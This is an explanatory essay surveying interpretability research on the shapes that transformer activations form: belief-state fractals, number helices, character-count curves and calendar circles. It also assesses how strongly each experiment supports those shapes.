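In most of the cases so far, researchers trained a network and then looked for a shape that described it. But if a network learns to predict a random process whose rules the researchers know, they can calculate the shape before looking inside the network.

In one example of a hidden Markov model, a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state or moves to another, then emits a letter, usually the one that matches its state. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the letters can't be sure which state the process is in, and so assigns each state a probability. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state.

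Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees the letter A, which state A emits with probability 0.8 and the other states with probability 0.1 each. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by its likelihood and divides by the total, so the belief becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05, the belief becomes (0.73, 0.135, 0.135) before the next letter. A second A would change it to about (0.956, 0.022, 0.022), and a B would change it to about (0.375, 0.555, 0.069).

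Because the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal belief in all three.

Every letter moves each point of the triangle to a new point. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted triangle that extends towards A's corner, and B and C do the same for their corners. After two letters there are nine smaller triangles inside those three, and so on. The set of reachable beliefs therefore consists of three distorted copies of itself, which can make it a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale. Calculating this set requires only the probabilities of the process.

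### The triangle in a trained network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on Mess3, a process like the one above in which each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter from up to ten previous letters. They then used linear regression to fit b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the network's 64-number activation, b is the correct belief, and W and c are the fitted constants.

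The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error at the last layer was 0.0004, so the typical error in each probability was at most about 0.02. A true fractal has infinitely fine detail, but the network can produce at most 88,572 points, one for each sequence of up to ten letters. The fractal is therefore an idealisation, and this experiment supports it only for details larger than the error.

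A regression with 64 inputs might find structure that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the data had a similar error on the other 80%. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the error fell along with the network's loss.

These controls leave open one alternative, that the network represents only its next prediction. In this version of Mess3, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the current belief in state A. The next-letter probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, only smaller, so such a network could pass the test.

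To distinguish beliefs from next-bit predictions, the researchers used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

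However, this worked only when they combined the activations from all layers. Shai and colleagues explain that a distinction irrelevant to the next bit can disappear before the final layer. Combining layers also weakens the test, because a linear map from 256 or more numbers can send 36 well-separated clusters to almost any arrangement. The result is good evidence that the network distinguishes the beliefs, but weaker evidence that it arranges them in the predicted shape. A stricter control would shuffle the 36 beliefs so that inputs that shared a belief before the shuffle still share one after it.

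The linear arrangement isn't mathematically necessary either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the same process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### A different fractal after attention

Exact updating is sequential, since each new belief depends on the one before, but attention processes all the earlier letters in parallel and adds up their weighted contributions. To see how this affects the geometry, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained single-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3. They recorded activations after attention and again after the layer's block of neurons. The activations after the block of neurons matched the belief fractal, while those after attention formed a clearly different fractal.

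They derived a formula for the earlier fractal by assuming that each letter contributes independently:

r = π + [the sum over positions s = 1, …, d of (p_s − π)]

Here d is the current position, π is the belief before any letters are seen, and p_s is the belief about the current state given only the letter at position s. In Mess3, each letter's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state.

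In the worked example, x is 0.05 and the factor is 0.85. After two As, the latest A adds 0.467 to state A's starting value of 0.333, and the earlier one adds 0.397. The total is 1.197, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.956. The other two states get −0.098 each. The three values add up to one, so the point lies in the plane of the triangle. But these values can't be probabilities, so the point is outside the triangle and the neurons have to correct it.

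The formula closely matches the observed fractal when each state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The deviations grow gradually outside that range, where the worked example's 0.8 falls, but the overall structure stays similar. The range includes one third, the probability at which the letters reveal nothing about the state, so the formula seems to work best when each letter is fairly weak evidence.

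It also predicts two details of the attention head, both of which Piotrowski and colleagues found. Each vector that the head adds should point towards one of the three corners, depending on the letter, and the attention to a letter should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back.

When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative. The process then leaves its state so often that evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later, so the contributions must alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should be unable to produce this alternation. In the experiments, networks with one head learned an incomplete shape and predicted worse than networks with two. In the two-head networks, one head added contributions and the other subtracted them.

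Without the revised formula, the difference between the earlier activations and exact Bayesian beliefs would have counted as an error in the geometric description. The formula explains most of that difference as a consequence of how attention works. It doesn't explain why the token vectors at the first two positions point opposite to the predicted direction. Piotrowski and colleagues also have no formula for how the neurons transform one fractal into the other.

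They also measured the variance in the final activations of a network with x = 0.15 and a letter probability of 0.6. The first two principal components held 77% of the variance, and the first three held 98%. A triangle is flat, so the first two would hold all of the variance if the activations lay on one. These activations therefore don't lie on a triangle, although a linear map can recover the triangle from them.

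### Several hidden processes at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, and tracking every combination of their values soon takes a large number of dimensions. For five independent processes with three states each, a joint belief covers 243 combinations and needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five such processes merged into a single stream of tokens. Two of the five were generalised hidden Markov models. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135 to hold as much. This was true even in networks with room for all 242 dimensions of the joint representation. The directions for different processes were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular.

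The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and keeping a separate belief about each process loses information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later expanded to more dimensions only when there was more noise. Training first produced a representation that treats the processes as independent when they aren't, so the simplification was in the network as well as in the researchers' description.

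*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that linear probes also recovered the separate beliefs about two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992.

### Large language models

All these networks were trained on the process itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models had to infer the rules of the process from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored very low.

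Part of this score doesn't depend on tracking the hidden process. The researchers also used sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous one. For most types of process, the activations on these simpler sequences predicted the beliefs surprisingly well. Activations on the true sequences usually predicted them better, and the size of this advantage correlated with what theory predicted, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86 depending on the model.

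On Mess3, the probes again couldn't separate beliefs from next-letter probabilities. On two of the other three types of process, they recovered more about the beliefs than the next-letter probabilities contain. On the last type, they did so for only about half the versions in most models.

Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations over the last ten letters with a different one. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implies, while inserting a random belief did not. But every belief includes information about the next letter, and this information alone could have caused the change. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is still unknown.

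*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that when language models infer the mean and spread of a distribution, their beliefs form curved manifolds rather than a flat shape like the triangle. Steering in a straight line caused unintended shifts, which steering along the curve avoided.

The evidence is weaker for text that looks natural. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions at a time as it wrote 400,000 short documents. The active direction followed a hidden process whose states formed a ring, and the process could move only between neighbouring states. A small transformer trained on these documents represented the correct belief with an R² of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text in which the process could jump to any state, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came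 from recognising the current direction, and only about 0.08 from knowing how the states follow one another.

The hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, so researchers have to search for triangles without knowing the correct beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B by grouping the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, and found 13 groups whose activity fitted a triangle or tetrahedron. If a group encodes a belief, the position inside the shape should predict the next token better than any single direction in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test in at least one region of the shape.

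He made three control groups by grouping directions at random, and none of them passed. But if the five passes had been distributed at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would still have failed about 29% of the time. The controls also did about as well as most of the real groups when he steered the model towards a corner.

The group with the best steering score seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Yet most of the examples lay near the second-person corner, and a language model used as a judge rarely classified them as second person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and argues that confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden states.

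## Numbers and character counts as curves

Some quantities in ordinary text, such as the value of a number or the length of a line, are easy to check, even though nobody knows the hidden states behind the text. Researchers can therefore compare a shape inside a language model with the right answer on every input. For both quantities, they have found curves that combine a steady trend with oscillations.

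### A helix for whole numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021 with a simpler type of neuron layer than Llama's.

They propose that the activation for a number a is approximately

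h(a) ≈ C · [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C, fit by linear regression, gives each of the nine functions its own direction in activation space. With only one period, the point would trace a helix, going round a circle while moving steadily along a line. The full formula has four circles that share one line. The circle for period 10 encodes the last digit, while the line and the circle for period 100 encode the rough size. For example, 37 and 47 share the same positions on the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the line and the circle for period 100.

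Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 partly from a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period. The transform had peaks at 2, 5 and 10, but the peak at 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. They chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

Such peaks are also weak evidence in general. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them at the same periods in a count of how often each number occurs in text, with no network involved. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but linear probes for the last digit did no better than guessing on it. The probes scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

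This is because a peak depends on averages. Suppose odd and even numbers are, on average, one unit apart along some direction. This produces a peak at period 2 however much individual numbers scatter around those averages. If they scatter by about 0.1, a probe can tell odd from even almost perfectly, but if they scatter by about 10, it is right only 52% of the time.

### Patching the helix into the model

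Kantamneni and Tegmark's stronger evidence comes from patching. For a sum a + b, they ran GPT-J with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for a, and measured how much the score for the correct answer to a + b rose. For comparison, they patched in the whole original activation for a, and a version that kept only its leading PCA directions. They repeated the experiment on five other tasks. The table gives the rise in score at the best layer.

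| Task | Whole activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

With nine dimensions each, the helix produces 86% of the whole activation's effect for addition and PCA produces 74%. PCA picks the nine directions that hold the most variance, so the helix must do better because it keeps variation that matters more for addition. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix produces 66% and PCA produces 85%, so the helix must leave out something in the activation that the model uses for multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix is sufficient for addition but may not be the full representation of a number.

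A formula with nine functions might fit almost anything, so they also fitted a helix to the numbers in random order. Patching in this shuffled helix had no meaningful effect. A helix fitted on 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The description has a limited range, though, because GPT-J's largest principal component jumps abruptly at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different region.

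The activations at the equals sign resemble a helix for the sum a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the models rotate one number by the other, as in the Clock algorithm for toy modular addition. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also tests why a model might use circles. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's number activations has an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers by adding their positions on this line gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right.

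The size of the errors explains most of this failure. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the unexplained 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 1.6. Adding two such positions gives a typical error of 2.2, but the nearest whole number is the right answer only if the error is below 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, they are that small about 18% of the time. A circle of period 10 tolerates larger errors because it only has to separate ten positions, which are 36 degrees apart.

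GPT-J's mistakes fit this picture. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. An error of 10 leaves the answer in the right place on the circles for 2, 5 and 10.

### Reading exact values with periodic probes

Earlier linear probes could estimate a number's size from activations but rarely its exact value, which suggested that language models store numbers imprecisely. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the probes. It examines the embeddings, or fixed vectors, that a model looks up for the numbers 0 to 999 before its first layer. Each number has only one embedding, so a useful probe has to identify numbers it never saw in training. The paper's probe does this by matching the embedding to a list of sine and cosine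 values for each candidate number.

This probe read unseen numbers with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models tested and consistently beat linear regression. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. The exception among the models was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings barely show a wave pattern. That model still got 99.95% of additions right, so accurate addition doesn't require periodic embeddings, although the model could form a periodic pattern in later layers.

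Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the test to later layers and to numbers in natural text, such as recipes and medical notes. They used a stricter probe in which each feature follows a single sine wave. Its accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and most scores below 80% came from the first or last layer. Probes trained on synthetic arithmetic prompts did poorly on natural text, much as the simplified networks in the bracket experiments failed on new strings. Probes trained on natural text worked on both.

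A simpler probe projects the activation onto a single plane and reads a digit from the angle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compares this probe with linear and nonlinear probes and reports that one can infer from a model's internal states whether its answer is correct.

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the pattern, but some interventions suggest that it does. In Llama 3 1B, the periodic probe misread the embeddings of four numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. Štefánik and colleagues took problems that models had got wrong and steered the activations towards the periodic pattern for the correct answer. At the best layers, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. Because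 the researchers supplied the correct answer, this experiment shows that later layers can read the pattern, but not that a distorted pattern caused the mistakes.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to read the sum of two numbers for every period from 1 to 150. The probes were reliable only for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They also found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one layer, that form separate clusters computing the sum for different periods. But to steer the model to a different sum by moving it around the circles for these periods, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. They take this as a sign that later layers also rely on something else.

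### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a language model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. The model receives text as tokens, so it has to infer how many characters each token contains, as well as how wide the lines are. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one of their prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and eight letters would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line, whereas a shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

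The researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the correct character count at every token. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This result is consistent with the model storing the count as a distance along one direction, but doesn't prove it.

To see the shape, they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. It took six principal components to capture 95% of the variance among the results, whereas one would capture all of it if the averages lay on a straight line. Within those six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks partly like a helix.

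The linear probe succeeded because it requires only one combination of coordinates that rises steadily with the count. Suppose that as the count rises, a point makes several full turns of a circle of radius one while a third coordinate rises steadily from −0.1 to 0.1. A probe that uses only the third coordinate predicts the count perfectly, although that coordinate holds only 0.3% of the variance. A high R² therefore shows that the activations predict the count. For the code to be linear, the count multiplied by a single direction would also have to predict how the activations vary with the count.

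This mistake slowed the researchers. They started with one-dimensional regression probes and patching, and made little progress until they looked at the features in a learned dictionary.

### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. The model would have to make the vectors for high counts much longer than those for low ones to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. But transformers rescale activations to a standard length before using them, which removes most of the difference between points on the same ray. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep all 150 distinct but take up a large share of the space.

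Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to those of its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The curve lies in only six dimensions, which is too few for this, so as two counts move apart, the cosine between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. They reproduced it without a language model by taking points on a circle with the ideal similarities and finding the best approximation in five dimensions.

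This construction amounts to keeping the largest few terms of a Fourier series, so the character curve is closely related to the circles in the number helix. Sines and cosines fit the real curve well but not exactly. They explain up to 10 percentage points less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. One reason is that the model represents high counts at a lower resolution than low ones, whereas a sine wave has the same resolution everywhere.

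### Building the curve and comparing it with the line width

The model builds the count mainly with attention heads in its first two layers. Each head attends by default to the line break before the current line, and after a certain number of tokens it shifts its attention to recent tokens. The size of this shift gives a rough count of tokens, which the head converts to characters at about four per token, correcting for unusually long or short recent tokens. For example, one head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, pushing the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has moved away completely, it pushes the estimate towards about 40.

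Each first-layer head moves the activation along a nearly straight line. The heads shift their attention at different points, so their combined output bends into a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model also stores the width of each earlier line on a similar curve, at the token for the line break that ends it. Other attention heads compare this width with the current count. If each were stored as a single number, comparing them would mean multiplying them, and the product doesn't determine how many characters are left. A count of 40 in a 100-character line and a count of 50 in an 80-character line both give 4,000, but 60 characters are left in the first case and 30 in the second. The inner product of two points on a circle depends on the angle between them, so it can be largest when the two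 values are close.

The vectors for character count and line width initially hardly align, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. The weights of one attention head, which the researchers call a boundary head, rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer produced almost no alignment.

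A single boundary head would leave some cases ambiguous. For example, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model combines several heads that rotate the curves by different amounts, and the sum of their outputs spreads the possible values evenly along a curve in two dimensions.

The final step compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, the two vary along nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. A word fits if the number of characters remaining is at least its length, so a straight boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. For "aluminum", 8 characters remain and the word needs 9 with its space, so its point falls just on the side of the boundary where the text should break to a new line.

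On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages scored an AUC of 0.91. Given one token that a line break should follow and one that it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model doesn't always guess the next word correctly. Gurnee and colleagues also expect the real decision to be more complicated than this boundary, for example when a word consists of several tokens.

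### Testing the curve

When the researchers deleted the directions that contain the curve, the loss rose sharply at tokens followed by a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They then patched the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for its true count and adding the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part changed whether the model predicted a line break.

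These results are good evidence that the model uses the count stored in this space, but weaker evidence that the thin curve can adequately replace the activations. The patch moves the average but preserves each activation's deviation from it, so it doesn't test whether the deviations matter.

Probes that estimate the count at individual tokens have a root mean square error of about five characters, which is large when a single character decides whether the line should break, as it does for "aluminum". The 95% figure describes only the 150 averages, and averaging over many tokens removes most of the scatter. Individual activations therefore form a wide band around the curve, in which tokens whose counts differ by several characters overlap. The representation gets sharper over the next few layers, which presumably helps, but a plot of the averages would show a clean curve even if individual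 estimates were too noisy for the task.

Understanding the mechanism let the researchers find inputs that disrupt the counting. In a wider range of text, they noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes, where the count might need to start somewhere other than the line break. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break.

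They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, but a few, mostly symbols used in code, reduced it a lot. The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. Nobody could have predicted this from the shape of the curve, which describes how the model stores a count but not which tokens can distort it.

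### A list of features or a curve

The dictionary that started the project describes the same count differently, using ten features that are each active over a range of counts. For instance, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the point between them. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the average curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, much as a few straight pieces can approximate a smooth bend.

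Gurnee and colleagues regard the feature and curve descriptions as dual views of one object. The count can be described as a set of feature strengths or as a position on a curve, and a boundary head as linking many pairs of features or as rotating one curve against another. If there were ten features for the count and ten for the width, describing that single rotation in terms of features would require up to 100 links. The researchers call this a complexity tax. They still consider the feature description correct, and it has the advantage that software can find it without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

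The curve is simpler, but the researchers spent a lot of time finding it. They could average activations by count only because they already knew that character count was the relevant variable. No such label is available for most concepts, and the researchers relied on features alone for the parts of the task that involve meaning.

The two descriptions are also not quite equivalent. In a separate analysis, the researchers found three features that are active over roughly the same range of counts. One is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active near the end of a line. Two tokens with the same count can therefore have systematically different activations, but averaging over all widths to draw the curve removes this difference.

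## Days and months as circles

Days of the week repeat, so a circle represents them better than a line. A circle keeps every day next to both of its neighbours, whereas a line puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and used them to argue that not every feature is a single direction.

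Any point in a plane is a sum of two directions, so treating a circle as one feature rather than two needs a reason. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent, which is how they describe latitude and longitude, or never active together, like features for different breeds of dog. If no rotation and shift can do this, the feature is irreducible.

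Points spread evenly round a circle pass this test. On a circle of radius one, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.8 or −0.8. The coordinates are therefore not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't make them so. Nearly all the points also have two nonzero coordinates.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores. The first is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, measured at the rotation that makes this amount smallest. The second is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second.

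The definition is hard to apply strictly to only seven days. A straight line passes through any two points, so if each day were a single exact point, a literal reading would class the week as reducible. It therefore matters whether the model also represents points between the days. In Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday and Wednesday respectively.

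To find the circles, the researchers grouped the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder and scored each group. Of the 1,000 in GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks something like intensity and changes the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

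### What the models do with the circle

Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

They then fitted an exact circle within the five leading principal components. At the token for the day, they inserted a different day's position on this circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so a position on the circle is nearly enough to specify the day.

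The researchers also moved the point to other radii, from the centre to twice the normal distance. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months with its ordinary addition mechanism, rather than by rotating as in the Clock algorithm. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they inserted part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition prompt, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

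The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but probes can't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. So the model has a circle for the month in the question and later one for the answer, but it does the addition in a different representation. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day and left the model to do the addition.

### One direction or a plane

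The original title of Engels and colleagues' paper, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, started an argument about the word "linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, had conflated two claims. One is that each feature has a single direction. The other is that features are linear in the strict sense, meaning that their vectors add together and scale with intensity.

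Olah would define "linear" by the second claim alone, and a circle can satisfy it. Each day is then a ray from a common zero point, with intensity varying along the ray and the angle changing from day to day. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat space, and non-linear only in that the space has more than one dimension.

Under this definition, the circle refutes the one-direction version of the hypothesis but not the version about adding and scaling. The second version would fail if Monday and Tuesday shared a direction and differed only in length, because making Monday more intense would turn it into Tuesday. The experiment with different radii is some evidence that Mistral doesn't encode days this way. It provides little evidence about whether the day simply adds to other features, because the researchers had replaced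 the rest of the activation with an average.

I think the choice of word matters less than which claim a method relies on. A probe for Tuesday needs only one ray, so it can work under either version, but to steer from Monday to Thursday, the experimenter has to choose a path between the rays.

Olah also warned against treating what remains after the first few principal components as noise. The vectors for neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, and the model may use extra dimensions to keep them apart.

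### The calendar in word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both the circle and these extra dimensions from text. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, after adjusting for how common each word is. Replacing each month with the next therefore leaves the adjusted table of co-occurrences almost unchanged.

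If the table were exactly unchanged, its main patterns of variation would have to be waves that complete a whole number of cycles per year. As with the parallelograms, word embeddings approximately follow this table, so their principal components should be sines and cosines. The sine and cosine with one cycle per year give a circle, those with two cycles give a smaller circle that the months go round twice, and so on.

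The co-occurrences fall off roughly exponentially with distance. In that case, if a full year has length 2, the wave with n cycles has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where a larger σ means a slower fall-off. This formula is for a continuous year. The same calculation for twelve separate months puts at most 63% of the variance among them in the main circle, and for seven days the limit is 66%. So even if the theory held exactly, a flat circle would miss about a third of the variance. The complete shape is a loop that ripples through many dimensions, much like the character-count curve.

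For a range that doesn't repeat, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples. A linear probe can still estimate the year from this curve by adding up several waves, and the estimate improves with more waves.

The circle doesn't depend on the months occurring near one another. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the entries for pairs of months from the co-occurrence table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski" and "beach", and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the calendar, while those of number words such as "one" and "seventeen" are not.

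The proofs cover word embeddings. The activations of language models have similar shapes, but they also depend on context in ways the theory doesn't describe. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the activations for the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. The theory does explain how GPT-2 could have a calendar circle that it can't use for arithmetic, since the circle can come from the text alone.

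### Curves through averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked whether the shape of a language model's activations matches the shape of its outputs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token of each question. They reduced the activations to 64 principal components, averaged the results for questions with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) exactly through the averages.

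They did the same with the outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. When the answer is Friday, for example, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and most of the rest on nearby days. The average outputs for the seven days therefore also form a loop.

The first two rows of the table show how closely distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

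| Measurement | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total distance from natural outputs, steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total distance from natural outputs, steering straight across | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
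| Reverse experiment: R² between the path found and the curve | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse experiment: R² between a straight line and the curve | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, and that straight-line distance is the wrong measure for activations. The second conclusion looks sound. The low correlations also show that the weekday and month curves are far from round. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances would correlate with distances along the circle at about 0.98, compared with the 0.89 and 0.53 measured here.

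The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If the averages for the 24 letters tested were all equally far apart in both the activations and the outputs, with no alphabetical structure, a curve drawn through them in alphabetical order would still have steps of about equal length in each space. Distances along the two curves would then correlate almost perfectly, as they would if both curves followed some other order.

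The researchers supplied the order of letters and ages, but they took the order of weekdays and months from the angle in the first two principal components, which is better evidence that the order is in the activations. But averages joined in a shuffled order could give a figure nearly as high as 0.999, so the two should be compared.

### Along the curve or straight across

The steering experiments are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the outputs. Along the curve, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer.

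On an ideal circle, Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them is 0.22 of the radius from the centre (cos 77°). No day is encoded there, and the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.8 of a radius away.

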